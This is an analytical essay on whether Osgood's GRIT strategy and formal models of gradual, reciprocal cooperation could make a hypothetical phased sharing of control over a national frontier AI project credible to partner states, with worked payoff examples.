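# Graduated reciprocal steps and the phased handover of a frontier AI project

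## The handover problem and Osgood's proposal

A frontier AI project is an organisation, here a national one, that builds the most capable AI systems of its day. In a hypothetical phased handover, the state whose project is ahead (the leader) gives other states (the partners) a share of control over its project in stages. The partners may be allies, rivals or both.

A leader might promise a handover out of self-interest. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists what other countries could offer the United States for a place in its project: money, skilled researchers, and priority access to the machines and factories that produce advanced chips. It also lists threats they could make, from an embargo on those machines to strikes on data centres. But partners will give something for a promise only if they believe it, and the leader may later gain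 more by keeping control than by giving it up.

The American psychologist Charles E. Osgood addressed a related problem in 1962, when he proposed that one Cold War superpower start winding down the arms race by itself. It would take small conciliatory steps, announce them in advance, and make them larger as the other side reciprocated. The plan became known as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A leader that borrowed the idea would give up control in small steps, each of which its partners could check and reciprocate, until no one could undo the sharing. It would have to reach that point before its own incentives changed.

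### Why the promise is hard to believe

A two-period example shows the handover problem. In the first period, the leader is ahead but still needs other states. One makes the machines that print advanced chips, another has money and engineers, and a third could start a rival project. The leader promises that if these partners help now and hold back their own projects, it will share control once the system works. In the second period, the system works, and the leader, having already received the help, decides whether to keep its promise.

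In an example with invented payoffs, if there is no bargain and everyone races, the leader gets 4 and the partners get 2. If the leader keeps the bargain, it gets 6 and the partners get 4. If it takes the partners' help and then keeps control for itself, it gets 9 and they get nothing. In the second period, the leader therefore gains by reneging, which here means stopping or reversing the promised handover. The partners can foresee this in the first period, so they refuse to help, because they expect nothing from helping and can get 2 from racing. The leader ends up with 4, although both sides would have done better under a bargain that held. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because both know that one of them will later gain by breaking it.

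The leader in the story may sincerely intend to keep its promise in the first period and still face the same temptation to break it in the second, perhaps under a different government. Suppose the partners think there is a probability *p* that the leader will keep its word even at a loss. Helping is then worth 4*p* to them, and they will help if *p* is above one half. Friendly acts may raise *p*, because they are evidence about what sort of government the partners are dealing with, but they do not change the gap between 9 and 6.

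To close that gap, the leader has to lower the reward for reneging before the temptation arrives. If the partners already held copies of the system, or enough of the machines that run it, seizing sole control might bring the leader only 5, and it would keep the bargain out of self-interest. Such a transfer is an irreversible step because the leader cannot take it back, whereas the leader can later cancel the effect of a reversible step. But a leader that hands over everything in the first period has no assurance that the partners will then help. Gradual transfer is attractive because it limits what either side can lose at any one moment.

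Forethought's proposal addresses the same worry with safeguards against American defection, for example if the United States took full control of the shared data centres after creating artificial general intelligence (AGI). The proposal uses AGI to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

### What a leader could share

"Sharing control" can mean several things, some of which involve little control. The mildest form is sharing information, such as safety test results or notice of the next large training run. The next is access, which lets partners use a finished model that stays on the leader's machines. Forethought's plan would give cheap, restricted access of this kind to any country that agrees to stop training frontier models. The leader can also share revenue. Under the same plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other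 founding members would hold 15% between them, and 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

In Forethought's design, votes are allocated by equity, so the United States could carry most decisions alone. Certain major decisions need both a two-thirds majority and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. These include the basic rules for how the AI should behave, its deployment, and any release of the weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. Forethought suggests encrypting them and giving each founding member a part, if the technique proves feasible, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to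 train and run AI models, can also be distributed. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches.

Finally, there is know-how, the methods engineers use to build such systems. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues imagine a world that makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

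These shares differ widely in what they let partners do. A partner with a kill switch can stop the project but cannot run it, and a partner with 10% of the revenue can do neither. Forethought openly says that the American majority is meant to make the plan politically feasible, and partners might well ask whether 52% for the leader counts as a handover at all. The shares also differ in how easily the leader can withdraw them. It can close an account overnight but cannot take back a copied file.

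### The position in December 2026

No state is publicly known to run a national frontier AI project of this kind or to have promised to share control of one. The scenario is a thought experiment, though people have been calling for a national project for some time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that the national security state would become heavily involved.

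So far the government's involvement has been looser than that. On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy but did not state what powers it would have, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest technology companies a week earlier and said that six companies had signed a "constitution" with standards for policing their own technology. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and leader of the task force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Under these arrangements the companies go on building the models. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission joins national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data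 into a research platform, but it has no mechanism for merging the companies' efforts. At the end of October the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) was still demanding public ownership, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

The signs of international sharing are weaker. In October, the United States and sixteen other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists the declaration's main areas as research institutions, the use of AI in research, and scientific talent. The declaration aims to widen researchers' access to advanced computing, which is at the mild end of the range above. Clayton's stated view weighs against a handover. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks that The News International repeated.

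### The spiral that Osgood wanted to reverse

Osgood was a professor at the University of Illinois, known for his methods for measuring the emotional meaning of words. His institute there published an 82-leaf version of the proposal, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, in 1960. He set the proposal out in the book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* two years later.

Osgood thought the arms race sustained itself. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard, that every move in the Cold War drew a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image" from the other side. Each belligerent step confirmed the other side's view of its enemy as belligerent and provoked a similar step in return. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a student newspaper's report of the talk, adds that he thought disarmament negotiations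 looked futile in that atmosphere. But how quickly each side copied the other gave him hope. If the two powers responded so readily to threats, they might also respond to peaceful acts. He cited the Soviet release of the crew of an RB-47, an American reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy's renewed assurance that U-2 spy flights had ended. After these, he said, each country's press portrayed the other noticeably differently. A change in the tone of editorials is weak evidence of a change in policy, and Osgood offered it only as a sign of what might be possible.

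Osgood (1983) explained the psychology behind the argument more fully in a later essay, *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*. He used the word "psycho-logic" for the habit of reasoning that if we are good, they must be bad. Sending troops to a friendly country on an enemy's border, for example, seems acceptable when our side does it and outrageous when theirs does. Stress makes this worse because it strengthens habitual responses at the expense of new ones, so frightened leaders are least likely to find a novel solution when they most need one.

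From this he drew a comparison with deliberate escalation, in which one side starts without asking the other, each step pushes the opponent to respond in kind, and the steps gradually grow. This raises tension until war or the threat of it settles the matter. Osgood proposed to keep the first three features but use the steps to lower tension and move towards a political settlement. In 1962 he called this "an arms race in reverse".

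A unilateral initiative, as he used the term, is much less than unilateral disarmament. His working definition at Harvard covered any military, cultural, economic or diplomatic activity that is peaceful in itself and gives the other side a pattern to copy. He suggested, for example, withdrawing from some foreign bases, or rebuilding the American early-warning system to work in both directions and show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

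### The six rules of 1962

Osgood's 1962 book set out ground rules for such initiatives, and the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quoted them. The reasons below come mostly from his 1983 essay, which repeats most of the rules.

1. The initiator graduates the risk of its steps according to the replies it gets. If the other side makes a genuine reply of suitable size, the next step can be larger. If it does not, the initiator goes on with steps of about the same risk.
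2. It varies the steps, both in kind and in place. Scientific, cultural, economic and legal measures count as well as military ones. Variety keeps the initiator from becoming weak in any single field, and it avoids pressing the opponent repeatedly at one point, which might feel like a threat and would narrow the ways of answering.
3. It keeps each step unpredictable until the announcement. The opponent should not be able to foresee its field, its location or its timing.
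4. It must sincerely intend to reduce tension. Osgood warned that allies and enemies alike would soon notice if it did not. He later added that threats and promises do not mix, since each destroys the credibility of the other.
5. It announces each step publicly beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. The invitation must not harden into a demand for a particular reply, because a demand implies punishment for refusal. Osgood believed that nothing would soften an opponent more than that opponent's own voluntary act of reciprocating.
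6. It persists for a considerable time, whether or not a reply comes at once and whatever trouble breaks out elsewhere. He compared the effect to steady pounding on a nail.

Osgood likened GRIT to courtship rather than marriage. Each party watches the other, and sometimes one leads and sometimes the other. Under its rules, there is no contract, and neither side owes the other any particular move. Kennedy's initiatives of 1963 soon partially tested the idea.

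Searches of the literature found no work that applies GRIT by name to an AI handover, so any such application is an extrapolation from Osgood's text. Most of the six rules apply fairly easily. A leader could open its test results first, then access, then compute, making each step public and inviting its partners to open something of their own. Opening test results to a partner while cutting off that partner's supply of chips would break the fourth rule. The third rule fits badly because it relies on surprise, which may help to weaken an opponent's hostile image of the other side, whereas partners who fear that the leader will stop halfway need a timetable they can hold it to.

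### The ten rules and the protection of the initiator

Osgood revised his list. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that a 1980 article of his has ten criteria and puts much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side takes advantage of the initiator's restraint. His 1983 restatement also has ten rules, grouped into those for maintaining security, inducing replies, and showing that the initiatives are genuine.

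The security rules, which now come first, forbid any initiative that would reduce the initiator's ability to answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable retaliation or cripple its ability to meet conventional aggression with a conventional response. Osgood treated the nuclear arsenal as a "security base" from which a state could take limited risks. He wanted it to be no larger than deterrence required and plainly designed for a second strike. Conventional forces could shrink too if they stayed at rough parity, and the reductions should start in the least tense regions.

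Two other additions concern credibility. The initiator must carry out an announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has committed to a reply. Steps should also be as unambiguous and as open to verification as possible, where verification means one party checking that another is doing what it agreed to do. Osgood thought this could help overcome mutual secrecy. Because early steps carry little risk, the initiator can choose ones whose meaning is obvious, and these may gradually reduce resistance to inspection. The list no longer includes unpredictability, the rule that suits a handover least.

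Osgood's advice to persist is in some tension with his advice to be cautious, both in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* and in his later lists of rules. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough to leave security intact, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary of a real change. If the strategy failed, the initiator could reverse them without major loss. But the ten rules of 1983 do not tell the initiator to reverse any steps. If the adversary does not respond, the initiator keeps taking steps but stops making them larger, and Osgood set no number of failures after which it should give up. When a leader shares AI, a step that is small enough to be safe and easy to reverse gives a doubtful partner little reason to change its mind, but an irreversible step would have to meet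 Osgood's security rules before the leader took it.

### GRIT and tit-for-tat

GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Both begin with a friendly act and then respond to what the other side does, but they differ when the other side does not reciprocate that first act.

| | Tit-for-tat | GRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Cooperates in the first round | Announces a small step, invites a reply, carries the step out on schedule |
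| After no response | Refuses to cooperate in the next round | Takes another step of about the same size |
| After a friendly response | Cooperates again at the same stakes | May take a larger step |
| After a hostile act | Copies it | Defends itself in proportion and keeps up the initiatives |

If a partner does nothing for two rounds and cooperates from the third onward, a tit-for-tat player cooperates once, refuses twice and resumes in the fourth round. The partner therefore has to cooperate once against a refusal before the player reciprocates. A GRIT player takes three steps of equal size and may enlarge the fourth, so here the initiator bears the loss from the partner's slowness. The difference grows if the partner never cooperates. If the initiator loses *c* with each step, a tit-for-tat player loses *c* in total, while a GRIT player loses *c* in every round for as long as it persists.

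Osgood accepted that drawback because he thought the other side often failed to respond out of suspicion, which only repeated acts could reduce. A tit-for-tat player responds the same way to suspicion and greed because it cannot tell them apart. Whether this harsher policy does better depends on conditions that can be stated exactly in formal models, including how long the players expect to keep interacting.

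GRIT's growing steps are its most attractive feature for a handover, and also the one that worries its critics. Ordinary tit-for-tat cannot move from sharing test results to sharing weights, because the stakes never change. GRIT can, but each larger step also increases the gain from cheating. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who argues that nothing in GRIT itself ensures actors who proved trustworthy on small matters will stay so when the stakes, and with them the temptation, are higher. This is the commitment problem in other words. Ten kept promises about test results are some evidence of a leader's honesty, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when sole control is worth 9 to it and shared control is worth 6.

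### Horowitz's objection

The American sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz made a broader complaint in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), summed up in its subtitle, "a strategy in search of a theory". He credited unilateral pressure with helping to bring about the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1963 test-ban treaty, and he thought it premature to give the strategy up. But he argued that supporters of unilateral and multilateral steps agreed on why disarmament was desirable and disagreed only about the route, and that neither group had explained why an opponent should follow.

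Horowitz found assumptions instead of an explanation. Advocates of initiatives assumed that the American and Soviet systems were converging, so that Moscow would be willing and able to follow an American lead. Horowitz doubted that they were converging, and thought ideology and national interest would keep the conflict going even if the two economies came to resemble each other. Advocates also assumed that officials under stress would behave rationally and that altruism was as strong a motive as self-interest. Horowitz also doubted that workers in arms factories would welcome a policy that threatened their jobs, but this was a response to the political scientist Mulford Sibley, not to Osgood. He advised starting with modest bilateral agreements on matters such as the spread of nuclear weapons and annual cuts in arms spending. He thought unilateral gestures might become feasible once those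 agreements had improved relations.

Osgood does not appear to have published a reply to Horowitz, but his later writing answers some of the criticisms. His 1983 essay is largely about the irrationality of officials and publics, and it presents small, concrete steps as a remedy that works on irrational people. His security rules also don't rely on altruism, since they require the initiator to keep enough force to punish an attack. But Horowitz's objection that the Cold War was a matter of national interests, and could not be dispelled by a change of attitude, still stands. Osgood's psychology explains how two states that would both gain from restraint can fail to see it, but it has little to offer when one state correctly sees that breaking the bargain serves its interests.

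### From rough equals to a leader and its partners

Osgood designed GRIT for two powers that could each destroy the other. Tension between them could fall a long way without either giving up its position, and his rules on parity and retaliation were meant to ensure that neither did. A handover, by contrast, requires one side to give up a lead.

Under the rule on retaliation, a nuclear power could follow GRIT for years and keep its deterrent throughout, because GRIT never required it to give the deterrent up. The nearest equivalent for an AI leader would be a full copy of the weights and enough compute to run and improve them. A leader that kept these would be safe if its partners cheated. But it could also resume sole control whenever it liked, so its partners would have gained little they could count on. This suggests that Osgood's security rules permit the early stages of a handover but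 obstruct the last one, though this is an inference and Osgood did not discuss it.

The partners are also in a different position from the Soviet Union, which did not have to trust American intentions very far because it had its own arsenal. Partners without a frontier project have no such protection and are the most exposed if the leader reneges, but Osgood's later rules mainly protect the side that moves first. Forethought's kill switches would partly fill this gap by giving the other founding members a way to make seizing the project less attractive. Partners also cannot respond in kind. Osgood looked for steps that the other side could copy, such as a halt in testing. A state with no frontier model would have to offer something else, perhaps a guaranteed supply of chip-making machines or a verified promise not to start a rival project, and the two sides would need some way to judge whether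 the exchange was fair.

Time may be the hardest difference to overcome. Osgood could advise patience because the balance he wrote about was fairly stable. If Moscow ignored three American gestures, Washington could make a fourth a year later on much the same terms. The leader's incentives may change faster than that. Each month it waits for a reply could bring its project closer to the point where it no longer needs the partners, and if the steps are all the same size, it might still hold most of the control when that point comes.

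## Formal models of cooperation that starts small

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to work out when small cooperative steps can lead to larger ones. Most models of this build on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3.

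By convention, T is the temptation to defect (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (0).

### How patient the players must be

Cooperation becomes possible if the players meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also reflect the chance that there will be no next round. A player who values all rounds equally, but thinks each has a one-in-three chance of being the last, has a discount factor of 2/3.

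Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat. Constant cooperation then brings 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat has to beat that figure, and could try either of these plans:

- Permanent defection brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2.
- Alternating between defection and cooperation brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperation is at least as good if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3.

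Tit-for-tat deters both plans only if δ is at least the larger of the two values, here 2/3. Responding to a single defection by defecting forever would deter both with a δ of only 1/2, because the other player would no longer gain from alternating. However, cooperation would never recover from a misunderstanding.

A high discount factor can also delay agreement. In Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The more they value the future, the easier the deal is to enforce, but the more they gain from holding out for better terms. A leader and its partners could all be patient enough to keep an agreement and still spend the available time arguing over shares.

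### Axelrod's tournaments and the cost of mistakes

Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play this game in a tournament. The first tournament had 14 entries and a program that moved at random, and each game lasted 200 rounds. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which won with an average of 504 points a game. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first, but it won again. It never outscored its opponent in any game, but it did well overall because it drew long runs of cooperation from many different programs.

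The result depended on which other programs competed. Axelrod calculated that a more tolerant program, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament. When someone entered it in the second, it finished 24th because other programs exploited its tolerance.

The programs also had accurate information about every move, which governments often lack. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races that did not end in war, includes imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the complications of unilateral steps and tacit bargaining. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have cooperated for ten rounds, and then one misreads the other's cooperation as a defection. It defects in the next round, the other copies that defection one round later, and they keep alternating until another mistake occurs. That mistake may restore cooperation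 or leave both defecting at once. In the long run, all four combinations of moves become equally common, so each player averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Rarer mistakes delay this decline but do not change the long-run average.

"Generous" tit-for-tat, which overlooks a defection with some probability *g*, repairs much of the damage. If *g* is one third, a feud ends after two retaliations on average. But generosity also makes cheating more tempting. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 at first and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − *g*, so cheating brings no net gain as long as 3δ(1 − *g*) ≥ 2. A very patient player can therefore be forgiven up to about a third of the time, and one with a discount factor of 0.9 up to about a quarter. At a discount factor of 2/3, the threshold for ordinary tit-for-tat, any forgiveness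 makes cheating worthwhile.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, whereas private ones lead to conflict traps. A state that knows its rival misread a step can see why the rival reacted badly, but if it doesn't know, the same reaction looks like unprovoked hostility. This is an argument for letting each side of a handover see how the other has interpreted a step before either responds.

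### Known endings and smaller pieces

The thresholds above apply when neither player knows which round will be the last. If two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth, because there is no later round in which to punish a defection. Both expect defection in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A handover is vulnerable to this problem because it is meant to end.

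Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, describes a partial remedy that the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner identified. Players can cooperate even in a single play of a game like the prisoner's dilemma if they make an indefinite sequence of moves within it. They can create such a sequence by breaking one large exchange into many small ones.

Suppose each side is to give up something that it values at 60 and the other side values at 100. A side that breaks its word loses 5 in reputation. In a single exchange, a side that cheats keeps 60 and loses only 5. If they split the exchange into twenty equal parts, a side that cheats at any step keeps only 3, and it loses 5 in reputation plus whatever the remaining steps would have brought. Neither side then gains by cheating, so the exchange holds to the end. Twelve parts would be just enough, because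 cheating at any step would then save 5, which equals the loss in reputation.

Without the reputational cost, each side would still save 3 by skipping the last part, and the exchange would unravel from the end as before. Every part also has to be small. If the last one cost 30, dividing the rest into tiny parts would not help. Test results and hours of computing time divide easily, but a model's weights do not, because a usable copy is worth far more than the same file with a tenth missing.

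### Stakes that grow slowly enough

In *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), the economist Joel Watson drops the assumption, made in the models so far, that each player knows what the other wants. Two partners jointly set the stakes, and each then decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows whether the other is a "good" partner, one who gains more from lasting cooperation than from betrayal. In the most efficient equilibria (an equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone), the stakes start small and grow, and good and bad partners soon behave differently. Two good partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. In a summary of the research project, Watson explains that low early stakes can induce a partner with no interest in long-term cooperation to cheat while the damage is still small, and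 gives arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this requires. State A is good but unsure whether state B is. For each unit at stake, A gains 1 in every round of cooperation and loses 3 if B betrays it. Betrayal also ends the relationship. A bad B gains only from betrayal, in proportion to the current stakes. Both states have a discount factor of 0.9, and the stakes cannot exceed 1. Lasting cooperation at full stakes is worth 10 to A, so A will start at full stakes only if it thinks the chance that B is good is above 3/13, or about 23%.

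If A is more doubtful about B, it can start with lower stakes, but it must then limit how fast they grow. A bad B will wait to betray if the next round's stakes are more than 1/0.9 times the current ones. A must therefore raise the stakes by at most 11% a round if it wants a bad B to betray in the first round, when A loses least. Starting is worthwhile for A if the value of the full series of rounds, multiplied by the chance that B is good, exceeds the expected loss in the first round.

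| A's estimate that B is good | Highest workable starting stake | Rounds of growth to full stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.73 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 48 |
| 1% | less than a ten-trillionth | 288 |

In this example, A can overcome any degree of pessimism, as in Watson's result, but greater pessimism takes longer to overcome. If a round took a month, the climb would last a year and a half at 10% and 24 years at 1%. Doubt on both sides would shorten the climb somewhat, since a bad partner that waited would risk being betrayed first. Still, partners that start out deeply suspicious of an AI leader may not have enough rounds to complete it.

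The partners may also be tempted to skip the gradual increase in stakes. If B has not betrayed A in the first round, A can infer that B is good, and both would like to move straight to full stakes. But a bad B that foresaw this would have behaved well in the first round, so the schedule works only if the partners keep to it after it seems to have served its purpose. In a companion paper, *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), Watson shows that a strong condition on renegotiation singles out one equilibrium that starts small, in which the types separate more slowly. For a handover, the need for commitment favours setting the timetable in advance over Osgood's practice of enlarging each step according to the last reply.

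### Signals that only a trustworthy state would send

One way to learn about partners is to wait for the bad ones to betray. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied another, in which a good state proves itself by an act of restraint. His *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) concerns the same spiral of fear as Osgood's work, but without the psychology. A military build-up can rationally increase a rival's fear even if neither side is biased. Weak states, and those that arms racing and war would especially harm, are the most likely to show restraint to signal good intentions.

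The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will. Such a reassuring act is a costly signal, which shows good intentions because a party with bad ones would not think it worth the sacrifice or risk. Kydd used the theory to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's conduct at the end of the Cold War.

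*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other state. For a hostile state, these payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 if the other exploits it and gets 0 if both defect. A weight α multiplies the first-round payoffs, so a low α makes the first round a low-stakes test. Each state knows its own type and believes that the other is benign with probability *t*.

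In the second round a benign state cooperates only if *t* is at least 1/2. When trust is lower than that, the first round has to reveal who is benign, and the payoffs determine which stakes will do it:

- A hostile state can defect at once and expect 2α*t*. If it pretends to be benign, it expects α*t* − α(1 − *t*) in the first round and 2*t* from exploiting a trusting partner in the second. Defecting is at least as good if α ≥ 2*t*.
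- A benign state that cooperates expects 2α*t* − α(1 − *t*) at first and 2*t* later. If it defects it expects α*t* and no cooperation afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

Between these limits, benign states cooperate and hostile ones do not, so one round is enough to tell them apart. Below the lower limit, hostile states sometimes imitate benign ones, and above the upper limit, benign states are too afraid to cooperate.

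Yoder and Haynes relate this to a dispute with offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. Offensive realists see a "Goldilocks problem", in which any signal is either too dangerous for a benign state to send or so safe that a hostile state will copy it. Kydd answers that suitable stakes exist at every level of trust. The formulas support him, but the range of suitable stakes narrows sharply as trust falls. With *t* at 0.3, α can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5. At 0.1 it must lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and at 0.01 between 0.0200 and 0.0204. A government that distrusted its rival that much would need to know the rival's payoffs with implausible precision. People who played the game in a laboratory also cooperated less than the model predicts.

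### Phased agreements and reversible steps

Uncertainty about the other side is one reason to go slowly, but phasing might help even without it. *Engineering Cooperation* (Langlois and Langlois, 2001) applies game theory to international agreements that states carry out in phases. As a simple case, suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, payoffs are proportional to the stakes, steps are reversible, and both sides abandon the agreement for good after any defection. For each unit at stake, a cheat gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. At constant stakes, a discount factor of 1/2 deters cheating.

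If the stakes rise by a fifth each round over a long period, the requirement in the early rounds falls to about 0.42 because more of the value lies ahead. But the stakes eventually stop rising, and the requirement returns to 1/2. Players who cannot meet it will foresee that the final phase will collapse, so cooperation in the earlier phases will unravel too. Players who can meet it could have started at full stakes. Under these assumptions, phasing achieves nothing that an immediate agreement would not.

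It helps if the early phases make later cooperation easier or withdrawal more harmful. *Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements* (Chisik 1998) models countries that specialise and invest in capacity for a particular partner's market. A breakdown would then do them increasing harm, which makes progressively lower tariffs self-enforcing. *Domestic reform as a rationale for gradualism in international cooperation* (Urpelainen 2011) models states that can carry out domestic reforms to make cooperation less burdensome, and that proceed gradually because of concerns about enforcement. A leader that placed data centres abroad and hired its partners' engineers might likewise find it harder to break away later, but progress in AI could reduce its dependence on those partners at the same time.

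Limited punishment is another reason for gradual steps. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, a country could respond to a broken commitment only by withdrawing equivalent concessions. Zissimos (2006), in *The GATT and Gradualism*, shows that if the initial breach is also limited, trade has to open gradually and can never become completely free.

### Cooperation that cannot be reduced

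Punishment is most limited when neither side can undo its earlier steps. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study two players who each choose a level of cooperation in every round and can never lower it. Raising that level reduces a player's own payoff and increases the other's. Lockwood and Thomas credit the economist Thomas Schelling with perhaps the earliest statement, in 1960, that irreversibility leads to gradualism.

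When players cannot reverse their cooperation, they cannot backslide, but they also cannot punish a cheat by cooperating less. They can only punish by withholding further increases. They therefore cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because there would be no further increase to withhold. For the same reason, no step can be the last, so if the players cooperate at all, the level of cooperation keeps rising without reaching its limit.

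That limit depends on the payoffs. If costs and benefits change smoothly, without kinks or jumps, cooperation converges to a level strictly below the efficient one for any discount factor under 1. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. The efficient level, which maximizes their joint payoff, is 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.40, rises to 0.50 and then 0.56, reaches about 0.69 after ten rounds, and approaches 0.80.

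A player at level *c* who skips a small step saves *c* times the size of the step in every round from then on, but forfeits the other player's next step, which is worth δ times its size because it comes a round later. For the step to be worth taking, the other player's next step must therefore be at least *c*/δ times as large. Once *c* exceeds δ, every step has to be larger than the one before, so the levels can no longer settle at a limit. In this example the limit equals δ. Each player still gets 0.48 a round at a level of 0.80, compared with 0.50 at the efficient level.

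The result is different when payoffs are linear up to a ceiling. Suppose each unit of cooperation lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6 and raises the other player's by 1. Cooperation then converges to the fully efficient level if the discount factor is above 0.6, and otherwise the players do not cooperate at all. With a discount factor of 0.8, they cover 25% of the distance to the efficient level in the first round, 76% after five rounds and 94% after ten.

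Lockwood and Thomas mention a less encouraging case in a footnote, in which part of the benefit arrives all at once when the other player reaches full cooperation. Neither player ever quite reaches it, so neither receives that part of the benefit, and even extremely patient players average about 0.5 a round when 1.5 is possible. This case may be the closest match to a handover, because a partner that holds nine tenths of what it needs to run a frontier model independently still cannot do so.

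For the smooth and linear cases, Lockwood and Thomas find that the inefficiency disappears as the rounds become shorter, because players discount less between rounds. This favours frequent steps, though checking each one takes time. They also find that a small degree of reversibility helps. Reversibility makes cheating more profitable but punishment more severe, and the second effect is stronger. If players can reverse their steps to any degree and are patient enough, they can move to full cooperation immediately.

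This argument and the case for irreversible transfers in a handover concern different effects, although they seem to contradict each other. Giving partners a copy of the weights could permanently lower what the leader gains by seizing control. Lockwood and Thomas's model has no such seizure, so an irreversible step mainly uses up a means of punishment. The model also assumes identical players, which they call restrictive, and a leader and its partners are far from identical.

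### Wheeler's objection

Wheeler's objection to GRIT, which Bidgood reports, applies to staged cooperation in general, because trust earned on small matters may not hold on large ones. States often keep modest agreements because they would gain little by breaking them, so a good record on such agreements may be weak evidence of how they would act when much more is at stake.

Watson's model offers a partial reply. If a bad partner does better by cheating now than by waiting, its failure to cheat is evidence about how it will behave when the stakes are large as well as when they are small. But this holds only while the stakes rise slowly. In the example with states A and B, a bad B would wait up to 21 rounds for a tenfold rise in the stakes. Suppose a leader makes ten promises about test results, and everyone knows that the eleventh will concern the weights and be worth ten times as much as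 each of the others. A leader that meant to break the eleventh promise would still keep the first ten.

The reply also depends on good partners staying good. In Watson's model, a good partner values lasting cooperation above betrayal. The leader in the earlier two-period example no longer does so once its system works. By Kydd's definition it has then become a hostile state, even if its promise was sincere. No test at low stakes could have exposed an intention that it did not yet have. Watson's reply therefore holds for a leader that hides its aims from the start, but not for one whose incentives change later.

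### Why a safe step may prove little

Osgood wanted initiatives that left the initiator secure, and a leader would prefer steps it could take back. But a leader planning to renege would prefer the same steps. Kydd observes in a note to *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* that the less military importance a concession has, the more likely an aggressive state is to imitate it. A concession with no military importance is cheap talk. A persuasive signal therefore needs what Kydd calls "some middling value of risk".

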